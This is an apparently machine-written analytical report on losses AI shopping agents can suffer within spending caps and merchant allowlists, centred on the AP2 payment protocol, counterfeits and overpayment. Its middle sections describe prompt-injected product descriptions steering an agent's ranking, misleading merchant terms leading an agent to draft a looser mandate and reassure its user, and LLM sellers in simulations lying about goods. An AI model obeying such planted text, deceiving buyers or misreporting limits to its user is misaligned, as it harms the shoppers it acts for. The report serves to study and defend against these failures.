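# Harms from deceived shopping agents that spending caps and merchant allowlists cannot prevent

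## What spending caps and merchant allowlists check

A shopping agent is an AI system that searches for goods, compares them and buys them for a person. Some agents use the same web pages as human shoppers, while others use software interfaces that merchants provide. Each agent relies on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that takes search results and product pages as input and produces the agent's next step. Sellers write much of this input, so a seller who lies can influence where the money goes without tampering with the payment system.

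A spending cap sets the most an agent may pay per order, per period or in total. A system outside the model, such as a wallet or a bank, enforces it. A merchant allowlist names the only businesses the agent may pay. Deterministic code runs both checks, so no language model's opinion affects the result. An agent with a $200 cap cannot pay $300, even if a seller deceives it.

A shopping agent can pay $190 to an approved marketplace for a fake handbag without violating its spending cap or merchant allowlist. Five kinds of harm can occur within these limits: counterfeit or misdescribed goods, prices higher than the shopper needed to pay, subscription traps, personal data handed to a seller, and false information passed back to the shopper.

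### What agents can buy unattended in late 2026

By December 2026 the best-known agents could pay for things, but most asked the user for approval first. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November for American subscribers to its Pro plan. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that before each purchase the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the business handles the real one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point. Shopify, whose software runs online stores, introduced a similar approval step in October. According to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026), agents can search a catalogue of more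 than a billion products and prepare an order, which the buyer then approves.

Google's agentic checkout leaves more to the agent. The customer confirms a product and a total price, and the agent completes the purchase on the merchant's website. Google says the order goes through only if the final price is at or below the confirmed total, and only at selected American merchants. These conditions act as a small-scale spending cap and merchant allowlist. Google advises customers who receive the wrong item to contact the merchant. It also backs the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it says lets agents exchange product and order information directly with merchants' back-end systems instead of through web pages.

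Companies are moving toward letting agents shop without a person approving each order, which makes spending caps more important. Constantin noted that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely and to set limits on spending, categories or time periods. Walmart announced an "Agent Gateway" in October, and Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026) described agent profiles, planned for November, in which customers could set spending limits and revoke an assistant's access. Quartz (2026) reported that when Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, Visa outlined spending limits and fraud controls for payments that agents initiate.

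An agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it, but the store decides whether to let it in, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), published in late October. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. As recently as June, panellists at a Fortune conference agreed that the industry was not ready, and one said that a customer could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase at all (Kahn, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, 2026). So most shoppers do not yet have an agent that can spend a monthly budget as it chooses. But the rules that would govern such an agent are already published, and anyone can read exactly what they compare.

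### Deception and its neighbours

Deception here means causing an agent to act on a false or misleading picture of an offer through statements, omissions or page design. For example, an agent looking for leather bags buys a plastic one that is listed as leather, though it may have reasoned correctly from what it read.

Prompt injection is a different technique from falsely describing a product. The seller, or someone else who can write on the page, plants text that gives the agent instructions, for example to rank this product first whatever the customer asked for. A filter can look for such instructions because they are out of place in a product description. It can't detect a false claim of "leather" the same way, because honest descriptions use that word too. A dishonest seller can use both methods on one page, and experiments do not always separate them.

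An agent can buy the wrong thing even when nobody deceives it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. Neither a $30 cap nor an allowlist that included the shop would have stopped that order. Mistakes therefore get past the same controls as deception does. But a more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes, and no adversary is adapting its methods to cause them.

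Stolen cards are the most familiar case for existing fraud systems. Someone pays with another person's card, perhaps through an agent of their own, without the cardholder's authorisation. At the panel that Kahn covered, Norman Menz, who runs the cybersecurity company Flare, said to expect both hijacked agents and agents running on stolen identities. When a seller deceives an agent, by contrast, the cardholder's own agent uses the card within limits the cardholder set, so there is no impostor for the bank to detect.

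### How AP2 turns a limit into a check

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows most clearly what caps and allowlists do, because its text states every rule. Google introduced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Stavan Parikh, a Google vice-president for payments, told Axios that the aim was to capture the buyer's intent reliably when an agent acts without the human present (*Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers*, 2025). The first version dealt mainly with purchases that the user watches. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) traces the autonomous mode to version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. Google plans to bring the protocol to its own products, starting with a personal agent called Gemini Spark, according to PYMNTS's *Google Builds a Cart That Shops While You Sleep*.

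AP2's core text, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds products, assembles the order and carries out the purchase. The merchant supplies and signs the order. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment, and a merchant payment processor takes the payment. The "trusted surface" is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise and obtains their consent. A language model may not run the trusted surface. It may handle conversations for a merchant or processor, but every role must do its verification in deterministic code, so every check in AP2 is a hard rule.

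The parties check mandates, which are signed digital records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or pay for. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular order. A payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for it. Each mandate has a closed form, which covers one finished order, and an open form, which sets limits on a future order.

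If the person is present, they see the finished order on the trusted surface and approve it along with its payment. If the person is absent, a purchase runs like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the limits. The trusted surface displays them and the user authorises them. They include a cryptographic key that ties them to this one agent.
2. The user leaves. The agent shops, and a merchant signs an order.
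3. The agent writes closed mandates for that order, signs them with its own key and sends them along with the open ones.
4. The merchant compares the order with the limits in the checkout mandate. The credential provider, and the card network where one takes part, compare the payment with the limits in the payment mandate. If any comparison fails, the agent gets an error and the purchase stops.

Both closed mandates carry a hash of the merchant's signed order, a short string computed from the order's contents. If a price or an item changes afterwards, the hash no longer matches. An agent also is not allowed to reuse an open mandate on another order until the previous attempt is rejected, which prevents it from buying the same thing from several shops at once. A separate constraint allows repeat purchases when the user wants them.

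There are ten constraint types in all. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines allowed merchants and line items; AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the other eight.

| Constraint | What the code compares | Type of data |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The merchant on the order with a list | Identifier |
| Line items | Product IDs and quantities with those the user accepted | Identifiers, numbers |
| Allowed payees | The business receiving the money with a list | Identifier |
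| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account with a list | Identifier |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The firm that starts the payment with a list | Identifier |
| Reference | The hash of the linked open checkout mandate with the expected hash | Identifier |
| Amount range | The price with a minimum and maximum, in one currency | Number, currency code |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones with a total | Number |
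| Recurrence | Time since the last use, and uses so far, with a schedule | Dates, numbers |
| Execution date | The payment date with a window | Date |

The right-hand column contains only identifiers, numbers and dates. No constraint covers what a product is made of, whether the brand made it, or whether another shop sells it for less. Outsiders can define more constraint types, but they must also supply an algorithm for evaluating them.

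The line-item check is the most elaborate of the ten, and it shows how much can be checked using product identifiers. Suppose the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. AP2's developers suggest treating the comparison between the request and the cart as a maximum-flow problem. Each requirement can send out as many units as the user asked for, and each product can take in as many units as the cart contains of it. Units can flow from a requirement to a product only if the product's ID is on that requirement's list. The order passes when the maximum flow equals both the number of items the user asked for and the number in the cart.

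Consider a shopper who wants one pair of shoes and one pair of socks. An order passes only if the number of items wanted, the number in the cart and the flow (the number of cart items that can be matched to the request) are all equal. Red shoes and socks pass because all three numbers are two. Red shoes and blue shoes fail because only one pair can count toward the shoe request and nothing in the cart fills the sock request, so the flow is one. If a merchant adds a pair of laces to the correct order, it fails because the cart holds three items but the flow is still two. The check therefore protects against padded carts, but it depends on each product ID referring to the product the shopper thinks it does.

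### The $199 sneakers

In AP2's worked example, an agent is sent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from a fictional shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows a payment of $0 to $200 and names Demo Merchant as the only payee. The open checkout mandate names the same shop and allows one unit of a single product ID. The mandates last an hour, and the agent signs a payment of $199 thirteen seconds after they are created.

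The payment passes every check. The amount, 19,900 cents, is between 0 and 20,000, and both currencies are US dollars. The payee's identifier, "merchant_1", is on the allowlist. The product ID in the cart matches the accepted ID, and both quantities are one. The hashes match, which links the payment to this order and the order to these limits.

The open mandate gives the product's title as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and the merchant's order adds the size. This difference doesn't matter because the code matches on the ID and ignores the title.

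If Demo Merchant shipped a counterfeit, the order would still carry the same product ID, title, price, merchant and "30-day returns" as an order for the genuine product. The two records would be identical apart from timestamps and random values, and the verifiers receive nothing else. AP2 notes that the ID will often be the SKU (stock-keeping unit), a code that sellers use to track their own inventory, so it cannot show that the goods are genuine. AP2 does make the merchant responsible for the integrity of its inventory, but no step in the verification checks whether the merchant has met that responsibility.

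Lowering the cap would not help either. The cap must be at least the price of the genuine article for the agent to buy it, so it will also allow a fake sold at that price. A $198 limit would block both the counterfeit and the original.

An allowlist can do better, because a shopper can shorten it. If the only permitted payee is the brand's own store, the agent cannot pay an independent counterfeiter. But a short list limits choice, and much of the reason to send an agent shopping is to compare sellers. Many shoppers will want a big marketplace on the list, which weakens the protection considerably. Aviv and colleagues point out that in a marketplace deployment AP2 can show the marketplace as the only merchant, while a smaller business behind it supplies the item and sets the terms. A shopper who allows a marketplace may therefore be approving businesses they have never heard of. A "permitted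 seller" is thus any seller the agent may buy from, whether the list names the business itself or a marketplace where it trades.

### Losses inside the limits

A loss inside the limits is harm from a deceived agent's action that satisfied every hard rule in force. It has several components:

loss = (P − V) + F + N

P is the amount the agent paid. V is the value received, measured as what a well-informed shopper would have had to pay for what actually arrived. F is any later charges that result from the purchase. N is harm other than charges, such as an address given to someone who shouldn't have it or a false belief about a medicine. Nobody can add N to dollar amounts exactly, so the formula is more a checklist than a calculation.

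This definition of V lets one expression cover two kinds of deception. If the $199 sneakers are fakes that an informed buyer would pay $20 for, the loss on the first term is $179. If they are genuine, but a misleading page kept the agent from finding out that another permitted shop sells them for $150, the loss is $49.

A cap bounds only P − V. Since V cannot fall below zero, the user can lose at most C on that term from a single order under a cap of C dollars. Harm from the product itself, such as a fire started by a counterfeit charger, counts under N, which no cap limits. The bound also grows with each budget period, so a budget of $200 a month permits $2,400 a year. AP2 also lets the user limit total spending across purchases. Its examples include a monthly schedule of up to twelve purchases and, separately, a total budget of $1,000. With both of these and a $200 limit per order, the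 agent has to stop after five purchases at the full $200. The worst case falls from $2,400 to $1,000, all of which could still be spent on fakes.

Later charges are harder to cap. If a $15 order starts a hidden $15 monthly subscription, the next twelve months add $180 to F. A cap on the original order doesn't limit those charges, and a cumulative budget catches them only if each one passes through it.

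The definition excludes deceptions that a spending cap or merchant allowlist stops. For example, a false advertisement might send the agent to a store that imitates a well-known retailer. If an allowlist is in force, the payment fails because the imitator's identifier is not on the list, so there is no loss to classify. Without an allowlist the payment would go through, which is a reason to have one. Similarly, if a seller persuades an agent with a $200 cap to buy a $240 pair of shoes, the payment fails, and the deception causes no loss unless the seller lowers the price.

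The remaining case is a pair of shoes, honestly described as thin canvas, that falls apart in a month. The shopper may well have paid more than the shoes turned out to be worth, but nobody misled the agent, so this is an ordinary bad purchase and does not count as a harm from deception. The boundary is not always this clear, because a description can be accurate in every statement and still omit an important fact. Omissions count as deception when they leave a misleading picture of the offer.

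Spending caps and merchant allowlists hold no matter what the agent has read, which is more than anyone can promise of a language model's judgment. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes the protocol as a way to constrain agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy", and within their scope the rules do that. A criminal who takes over an agent completely still cannot empty a bank account through a $200 mandate, or send the $200 to a business off the list. A malfunctioning agent cannot place the same order forty times. A merchant cannot raise the price of an order once the closed mandates for it are signed, although in an unattended purchase it can set any price up to the cap before then. For someone who lets an agent buy only groceries, from one supermarket, at $80 a week, the controls remove most of the ways to lose serious money, though the $80 may still buy less than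 it should.

The signed records are also useful afterwards because they establish what the user approved and what the merchant offered. But as Luitel observes, they do not determine who bears the loss.

### Two studies of AP2

Researchers have examined AP2 for this gap between a valid purchase and an intended one. In the broader analysis, published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the software company Intuit went through version 0.2 stage by stage for five ways of deploying it. They catalogued 48 threats, eight of which reached a "high" severity rating in at least one deployment.

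Most of the catalogue concerns conventional security threats, such as stolen signing keys, tampered software, and platforms that mix up their customers' data. Ten of the 48 threats belong to a family Aviv and colleagues call semantic manipulation, in which every signature is genuine but the mandate does not match what the user wanted. Two of the eight high-rated threats are in this family. In one, an attacker plants misleading material in the information an agent uses before anyone signs anything. In the other, an attacker interferes with the inputs and outputs of the agent's software tools. A separate entry, not rated high, covers marketplaces that conceal the actual seller.

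Misleading material before signing only narrowly rates as "high". The scoring system averages two numbers from 0 to 10, one for conventional severity and one for how much the agent's autonomy makes matters worse, then multiplies by 0.97 because the attacks have so far been seen only in demonstrations. This threat scores (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or 7.2, and the high band begins at 7.0. The scores also assume that the operator has no defences in place. The bands do seem reproducible, since eight outside raters, each scoring fifteen threats, chose the original band in 111 of 120 ratings.

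In one of the team's demonstrations, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Misleading terms from the merchant, together with a weakened internal check, lead the agent to draft a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The user, reassured by an explanation about headroom at checkout, approves it, and the merchant charges $80. The cap worked as written, but the agent had been deceived before the cap was set. By the definition above, this is a loss inside the limits, because the approved ceiling was $80 even though the user had asked for $50. Aviv and colleagues propose a deterministic remedy in which the trusted surface rejects any ceiling above the user's stated limit and points out a missing payee restriction. This would prevent the $80 charge, but not a loss where the merchant charges $50 for a camera that doesn't match its description.

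The team found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. Their results show that such failures can happen in a plausible system, but how often they would happen in a commercial one is unknown.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports a smaller and more direct test, run in January on the protocol's first version. The researchers built a working AP2 shopping system on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it the single task of finding a new pair of basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten ordinary trials, it recommended sensible shoes. The researchers then played a dishonest merchant who controls only a product's description, and planted text there telling the agent to favour the product. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials with the planted text. In six of them, the ranking plainly contradicted the user's request, such as a preferred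 brand. In the other four, the product matched enough of the request that it was unclear how much the planted text had affected the ranking. The resulting mandates were valid in every trial.

With only ten trials, ten successes are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The test used one shopping request, hand-written attacks and one model. That model was already old by late 2026, and a newer one might resist the same text. Debi and colleagues measured which product the agent ranked first in the mode where a person approves the order, so an attentive shopper could still have rejected that product.

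The attack used prompt injection rather than a false claim about the shoes. It is good evidence that a seller's text can change what the agent recommends while every AP2 check passes, but it does not show how the agent would have handled a false claim that contained no instructions. A newer model or a good filter might reduce the attack's success rate from ten out of ten to zero, but neither would change what the mandates verify. Version 0.2 leaves the agent's interpretation of the user's request outside the specification, just as the first version left the agent's choice of shoes unprotected.

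## Counterfeit and misdescribed goods from permitted sellers

Third-party sellers supply much of what marketplaces offer, and the marketplace may never own or inspect their goods. If a shopper puts a marketplace on an allowlist, the agent's purchases there pass the allowlist check no matter which seller fills the order.

### From the marketplace to the parcel

Amazon, which for now blocks outside agents, lets several sellers share one product page. They share the title, photographs and reviews, and each seller adds a price and delivery terms. A counterfeiter who joins the page gets an accurate description of the genuine product and years of honest reviews. An agent could check every sentence on the page and find nothing false, because they accurately describe the other sellers' stock.

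Under a practice called commingling, an Amazon customer could choose an honest seller and still receive a counterfeiter's unit. Amazon stores goods for many sellers, and it used to fill orders with the nearest matching unit, "even if that inventory belonged to a different seller", according to Amazon's *Commingling practices will end effective March 31, 2026*. Amazon ended the practice for stock shipped to its warehouses on or after 31 March 2026. Resellers must now put Amazon's own barcode sticker on each unit, while brand owners can use the manufacturer's barcode. Units already in the warehouses stay under the old rules, according to PPC Land's *Amazon ends FBA commingling on March 31*, so pooled stock could still reach customers after the deadline.

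The stickers make it easier to trace a fake to whoever sent it in, but they don't show whether a unit is genuine. Sellers still share product pages. One reseller who replied to Amazon's notice complained that a brand's formal approval is worth little when "anyone can sell on the listing". Another reported that one manufacturer barcode had seven Amazon product IDs. AP2's line-item check can be no more reliable than the catalogue that assigns those IDs.

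Sellers can also change a product page while keeping its old reviews. In a hijacked listing, a seller takes over another seller's page and alters the title or photographs. In a repurposed listing, a seller puts a new product on its own old page, so that good reviews of a phone case appear to recommend a charger. An agent might notice this because the old reviews may still mention phone cases. It doesn't have this clue when a counterfeiter joins an accurate page, because the reviews match the product described.

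A shopper who puts a marketplace on an allowlist relies on that marketplace's own checks on sellers. In July 2026, the European Commission found AliExpress's checks seriously inadequate and fined it €550 million under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal sales (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress had 193 million European users last year, and the Commission had fined Temu €200 million in May (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

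AliExpress ran a mandatory system for checking that traders had a brand's authorisation. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), the Commission judged the system ineffective and understaffed, and found that some traders deliberately put products in the wrong category to avoid stricter requirements. IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress EUR550 million over illegal product risks* (2026) reports that illegal products could stay up for several weeks while the platform's advertising and recommendation systems made them more visible. An agent that starts from the platform's search results could therefore see these listings first.

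AliExpress disputes the decision and told reporters that the fine was disproportionate and ignored significant improvements (Fortune, 2026). The penalty covers conduct until at least June 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The decision concerns the platform's systems and makes no findings on individual listings, so it gives no counterfeit rate.

### What would reveal each defect

Counterfeiting is one of five problems that can occur with goods from a permitted seller. Each requires different evidence, most of which isn't on a product page.

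| Defect | Evidence that would reveal it before purchase | When the shopper is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | The brand's word on whether it supplies this seller | On comparison with a genuine item, or never |
| Misdescribed | The maker's specification, or an independent measurement or test | On arrival or after some use |
| Used, sold as new | A serial number with an earlier activation date, or photographs of the actual unit | On arrival, unless someone has cleaned it well |
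| Unsafe | A laboratory report for that batch, or a recall notice | After an injury, or never |
| Never delivered | Proof that the seller holds the item | When the delivery date passes |

One parcel can have several of these defects. The American Apparel & Footwear Association, a trade group, tested 39 counterfeit fashion items and found that 16 failed safety standards, according to Fibre2Fashion's *41% of fashion counterfeits fail safety standards*. A product can also be unsafe without being fake, such as a dangerous charger that a little-known company makes and sells under its own name.

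### Why some defects stay hidden

Economists classify a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use. A shoe's colour is a search quality, and whether the shoe rubs after an hour's walk is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. For example, few people can tell from wearing a garment whether its dye contains a harmful chemical.

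Online shoppers have to wait for delivery to check some qualities they could check in a shop, such as whether a bag is leather. An agent is at a greater disadvantage because it relies on the seller's text and photographs, and even after delivery it won't find out that the bag is plastic unless the shopper tells it.

Whether a product is genuine can be any of the three types of quality, depending on how good the fake is. A misspelt logo in a photograph can reveal a fake before purchase. Others are harder to catch, such as a fake Charlotte Tilbury setting spray that was identifiable only by its "cloying floral scent" (Retail Gazette, *Which? warns two thirds of beauty products sold online are ‘likely fake’*). The best fakes may never be detected. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants tougher enforcement, warns of "superfakes" that copy packaging, serial markers and even authentication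 materials (Watts, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Comment*). In a survey of 1,000 South Korean consumers, some who had bought fakes by mistake saw little difference from the real thing (Inside Retail Asia, 2025, *Most South Koreans don’t claim refunds on fake purchases, study finds*).

When shoppers can't judge quality, sellers of genuine goods can also be driven out of the market. George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the handbags of one brand on a marketplace are genuine and worth $190, and the other half are fakes worth $20. A shopper who can't tell them apart should pay no more than the average, $105. Sellers who paid $150 for each genuine bag lose money at that price and leave. Once only fakes remain, shoppers who know this offer $20, and the trade in genuine bags ends even though some people would pay $190 for one.

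Ratings, guarantees and brand names usually keep real marketplaces from unravelling this far. The argument also depends on buyers becoming suspicious and lowering their offers. An agent that believes every listing would keep paying $190 regardless of what arrives, so selling fakes would stay profitable.

### Simulated markets of sellers and buyers

Two 2026 experiments used language models as both buyers and sellers in such a market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. High-quality goods cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and were worth $12 to a buyer. Low-quality goods cost $2, sold for $3 and were worth $4. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. A seller who passed off a low-quality item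 as high-quality made $6, compared with $4 for selling a real high-quality item, and the buyer lost $4.

At these prices, a buyer gains $4 from a true claim of high quality and loses $4 from a false one, so buying makes sense if more than half of the claims are true. In the version where ratings were the only restraint on sellers, they averaged 357 sales per run over five runs, and about 46 of those, or 13%, were low-quality goods sold as high-quality. A purely profit-seeking seller would have lied every time, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so no seller ever lost a sale over a bad rating.

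Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, set at $8 for high-quality goods. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if it proved false, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Sales made on false claims fell to 14 out of about 462, or 3%, and the buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds one quarter. The deposit only deters lying if buyers can recognise a fake after it arrives. For a superfake that nobody recognises, p is close to zero and the seller still earns almost $6 by lying.

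The deposits worked less well when the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war. Sellers still made an average of 8 false sales per run with deposits, compared with 10 without them. Both numbers are well below the original 46, perhaps because sellers in this test could also exchange messages. Each condition had five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of the main result is more reliable than its size.

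Lei and colleagues describe the sellers' cheating as autonomous, but the instructions they gave the sellers came close to inviting it. The instructions set profit as each seller's sole objective and allowed it to advertise any quality, regardless of the true one. When questioned before acting, every seller said it planned to exploit the final rounds, when ratings would no longer matter. The results show how GPT-4o behaves when it is allowed to lie, and a commercial seller's agent may behave differently under ordinary instructions.

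*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also tested ordinary instructions, with newer models. In its simulated second-hand marketplace, 100 agents both buy and sell, with stock taken from a public sample of eBay listings. The software separately records each item's owner and condition, so the researchers can compare what a seller claims with what it has. They ran three of these markets for 30 simulated days, then continued copies of each for another seven days with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. Those 20 agents had ordinary instructions, added deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. Testing every model with each set of instructions in all three markets took 45 runs.

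The ordinary instructions required sellers to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Yet in 141 of the tested sellers' 916 agreed deals (15.4%), the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Only seven listings for items the seller didn't own, and two that overstated the item's condition, led to completed sales. Most of the 141 deals probably occurred because an agent sold the same item more than once, in which case a buyer would never receive it.

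When agents were ordered to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4%, or 370 of 1,109 deals. The number of listings that led to a sale of an item the seller didn't own rose from seven to 61. The share reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4 but rose only from 13.1% to 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings per tested agent increased from $20 to $33, mostly because sellers took money for items they never had. The marketplace's records barely reflected these changes, showing 83% of deals as completed, compared with 86% under ordinary instructions.

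Buyers who met a seller in person could inspect the item first, but the inspection tool was flawed and usually returned the quality figure stored with the listing instead of checking the item. Of 16,396 inspections, 16,357 matched the seller's stated condition. In the runs with exploitative sellers, an inspection contradicted the listing in 38 deals, and buyers cancelled 31 of them.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of reliable inspections, assuming that buyers would refuse every bad item they inspected. Exploitative agents would then earn $18.18 a week and ordinary ones $17.65, so cheating would earn them little extra. The 14 bad sales that remained were all of shipped goods, which had no inspection step, and most things a shopping agent buys are also shipped.

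The simulation has no physical deliveries, refunds or disputes, and it uses text descriptions in place of photographs. Its highest fraud rates come from sellers instructed to cheat. Wang and colleagues therefore say that their results don't estimate fraud on any live platform. The experiment is better evidence that a marketplace can record a sale as successful when the buyer has paid for nothing.

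### How common counterfeits are

When authorities buy goods to test, they tend to choose ones they suspect. Seoul's city government tested branded goods from platforms such as AliExpress and Temu three times between August and December 2025. In August it judged 15 of 20 very cheap items sold under Korean brand names to be counterfeit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Out of Four Ultra-Low-Priced Overseas Direct Purchase Products Are "Counterfeits"*. An accredited laboratory found that all 16 items in an October batch were fake, according to Asia Business Daily's *No Wonder the Prices Were Unbelievably Low*, and so were all ten in a December batch, according to the same newspaper's *All Products Found Counterfeit on AliExpress and Temu*.

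That makes 41 fakes out of 46. Seoul chose goods priced below normal, so the figure is a poor guide to a platform's whole catalogue. But an agent told to find the lowest price will tend to favour such goods, so its risk may be closer to Seoul's figure than an ordinary shopper's would be.

The most detailed test of marketplaces more familiar to Western shoppers comes from Which?, a British consumer organisation. It bought 34 cosmetics advertised under well-known brand names from third-party sellers, checked them by eye and compared them with genuine products from trusted retailers. According to Securing Industry, Which? judged 23 of them likely to be counterfeit: four of 11 from Amazon, eight of 11 from eBay, five of six from TikTok Shop and all six from Vinted. The samples are so small that, even if the 11 Amazon products had been chosen at random, the true share of fakes could plausibly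 be anywhere from 11% to 69%.

Popularity and price were poor guides in that test. Two eBay listings for products by The Ordinary had more than 2,600 sales between them, according to Which?'s *At least two thirds of cosmetics we bought from online marketplaces*. An agent might have flagged the discount on a suspect Maybelline mascara, which cost £8.07 instead of the usual £12.99. But the fake setting spray cost more than the official retail price, according to Retail Gazette.

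France has a larger official programme, though it measures safety and not authenticity. Investigators from its consumer-protection authority, the DGCCRF, order goods as ordinary customers would, according to a French government statement published by the Assemblée nationale. In a sample of nearly 600 products from seven foreign marketplaces, 75% broke the rules and 46% were dangerous, according to Retail Systems' *Almost half of products from foreign online retailers are “dangerous”*. The investigators concentrated on children's products, electronics and things that touch the skin. The DGCCRF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* puts the dangerous share of its online samples at 25% in 2023 and 45% in 2025. It attributes the later figure to this targeting, so the increase doesn't prove that marketplaces became more dangerous.

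Broader measures avoid the problem of hand-picked samples, but none directly measures the risk on an ordinary order, which is probably well below the rates in targeted tests. Research released with guidance from the UK Intellectual Property Office found that one in four buyers of second-hand clothing had unknowingly bought a fake in the past year (Ndure, 2026, *UK issues guidance on spotting counterfeit secondhand fashion*), but buyers can report only the fakes they have since recognised. US customs officers seized more than 79.4 million counterfeit items in a single fiscal year (Sulewski, 2026, *How to Avoid Counterfeit Products this Back-to-School Season*), but the number they missed is unknown. An OECD estimate cited by Watts put counterfeit and pirated goods at up to 2.3% of world trade in 2021, but that includes many goods that marketplace shoppers would never see.

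### Allowing only brand-owned stores

A shopper can avoid much of this risk by allowing only stores that the brands run themselves. This excludes independent counterfeiters and largely removes the problems of shared pages, pooled stock and hijacked listings. A person has to confirm that each store really belongs to the brand, but can do so once, so the agent doesn't have to judge every listing.

Restricting the agent to brands' official stores works less well against misdescribed or unsafe goods than against counterfeits. A brand can exaggerate what its own product does, and the maker of a dangerous charger can open an official store. The shopper also gives up most second-hand goods and any brand that sells only through retailers.

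Limiting an allowlist to brands' own stores can also make shoppers pay more. The European Consumer Centre France's *Counterfeiting* describes a shopper who finds a pair of shoes too expensive on the brand's website, orders them for much less elsewhere and receives a poorly stitched pair that may be fake. A brand-only list would block that purchase, but it would also block discounts on genuine goods from other sellers.

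Suppose a jacket costs $120 from the brand and $90 on a marketplace, a fake is worth $15, and the shopper values the genuine jacket at $120. If q is the chance of a fake, the marketplace purchase leaves the shopper better off by

30 − 105q dollars

on average, ignoring refunds and any danger from the fake. The two choices break even when q is about 29%. At 2.3%, the OECD's share for world trade, the brand-only rule costs the shopper about $28 per jacket. At the 41 in 46 that Seoul found among suspicious bargains, it saves about $64. The right list therefore depends on a probability that the shopper usually doesn't know and that varies from one offer to the next. The case for a short list is stronger for medicines or chargers, where a fake can injure someone.

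Adding authorised retailers would recover some of the lost choice, provided the agent can get reliable records of which sellers a brand has approved. Even then, someone who asks for a good waterproof mascara without a brand in mind has to choose the brands before the agent can start, which is much of the work they wanted the agent to do.

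## Paying more than necessary within the cap

An agent can buy genuine goods from a reputable seller and still pay too much for them. Overpaying is the price paid minus the lowest available price for an offer that meets the request equally well:

overpayment = p − m

Here p is the total the agent paid, and m is the lowest total, including delivery and unavoidable fees, that a permitted seller would have charged for an equally good offer. When the goods are as described, this overpayment is the P − V term of a loss inside the limits.

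Suppose a store lists the same pair of running shoes twice, at $139 and at $199, with the same size, delivery date and return terms. If the store is on the merchant allowlist, the agent can buy the $199 pair under a $200 cap, and the shopper pays $60 more than necessary. AP2's line-item check would also allow the purchase if the mandate names the product ID of the more expensive listing.

A cap of C dollars limits the overpayment to C − m, which is $61 here. Lowering the cap to $150 would reduce the maximum overpayment to $11. But only a shopper who already knows the shoes sell for about $139 can safely choose $150, and finding that price is a large part of the agent's job.

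### Which high prices involve deception

A shop that charges $199 for shoes that cost $139 elsewhere deceives nobody if it states the full price from the start. If the agent buys there without looking further, the shopper overpays because the agent searched badly.

Hidden fees can mislead an agent that compares prices. Suppose search results list a pair of shoes at $129, and a $45 handling charge appears at checkout. An agent that chose them over a rival's all-in price of $139 relied on a misleading price, even if the page disclosed the full $174 before payment. A US federal rule in force since May 2025 restricts this practice, known as drip pricing, but only for short-term lodging and live-event tickets. Sometimes the missing amount never appears. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a resort page that lists a nightly rate but omits the tax, so an agent that has read the whole page still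 can't tell whether the stay fits its budget.

The clearest case of deception is a false reference price, such as "Was $299, now $199" on shoes the shop never sold at $299. A true former price can also make a poor offer look attractive, but the agent then has the facts it needs to judge the offer correctly.

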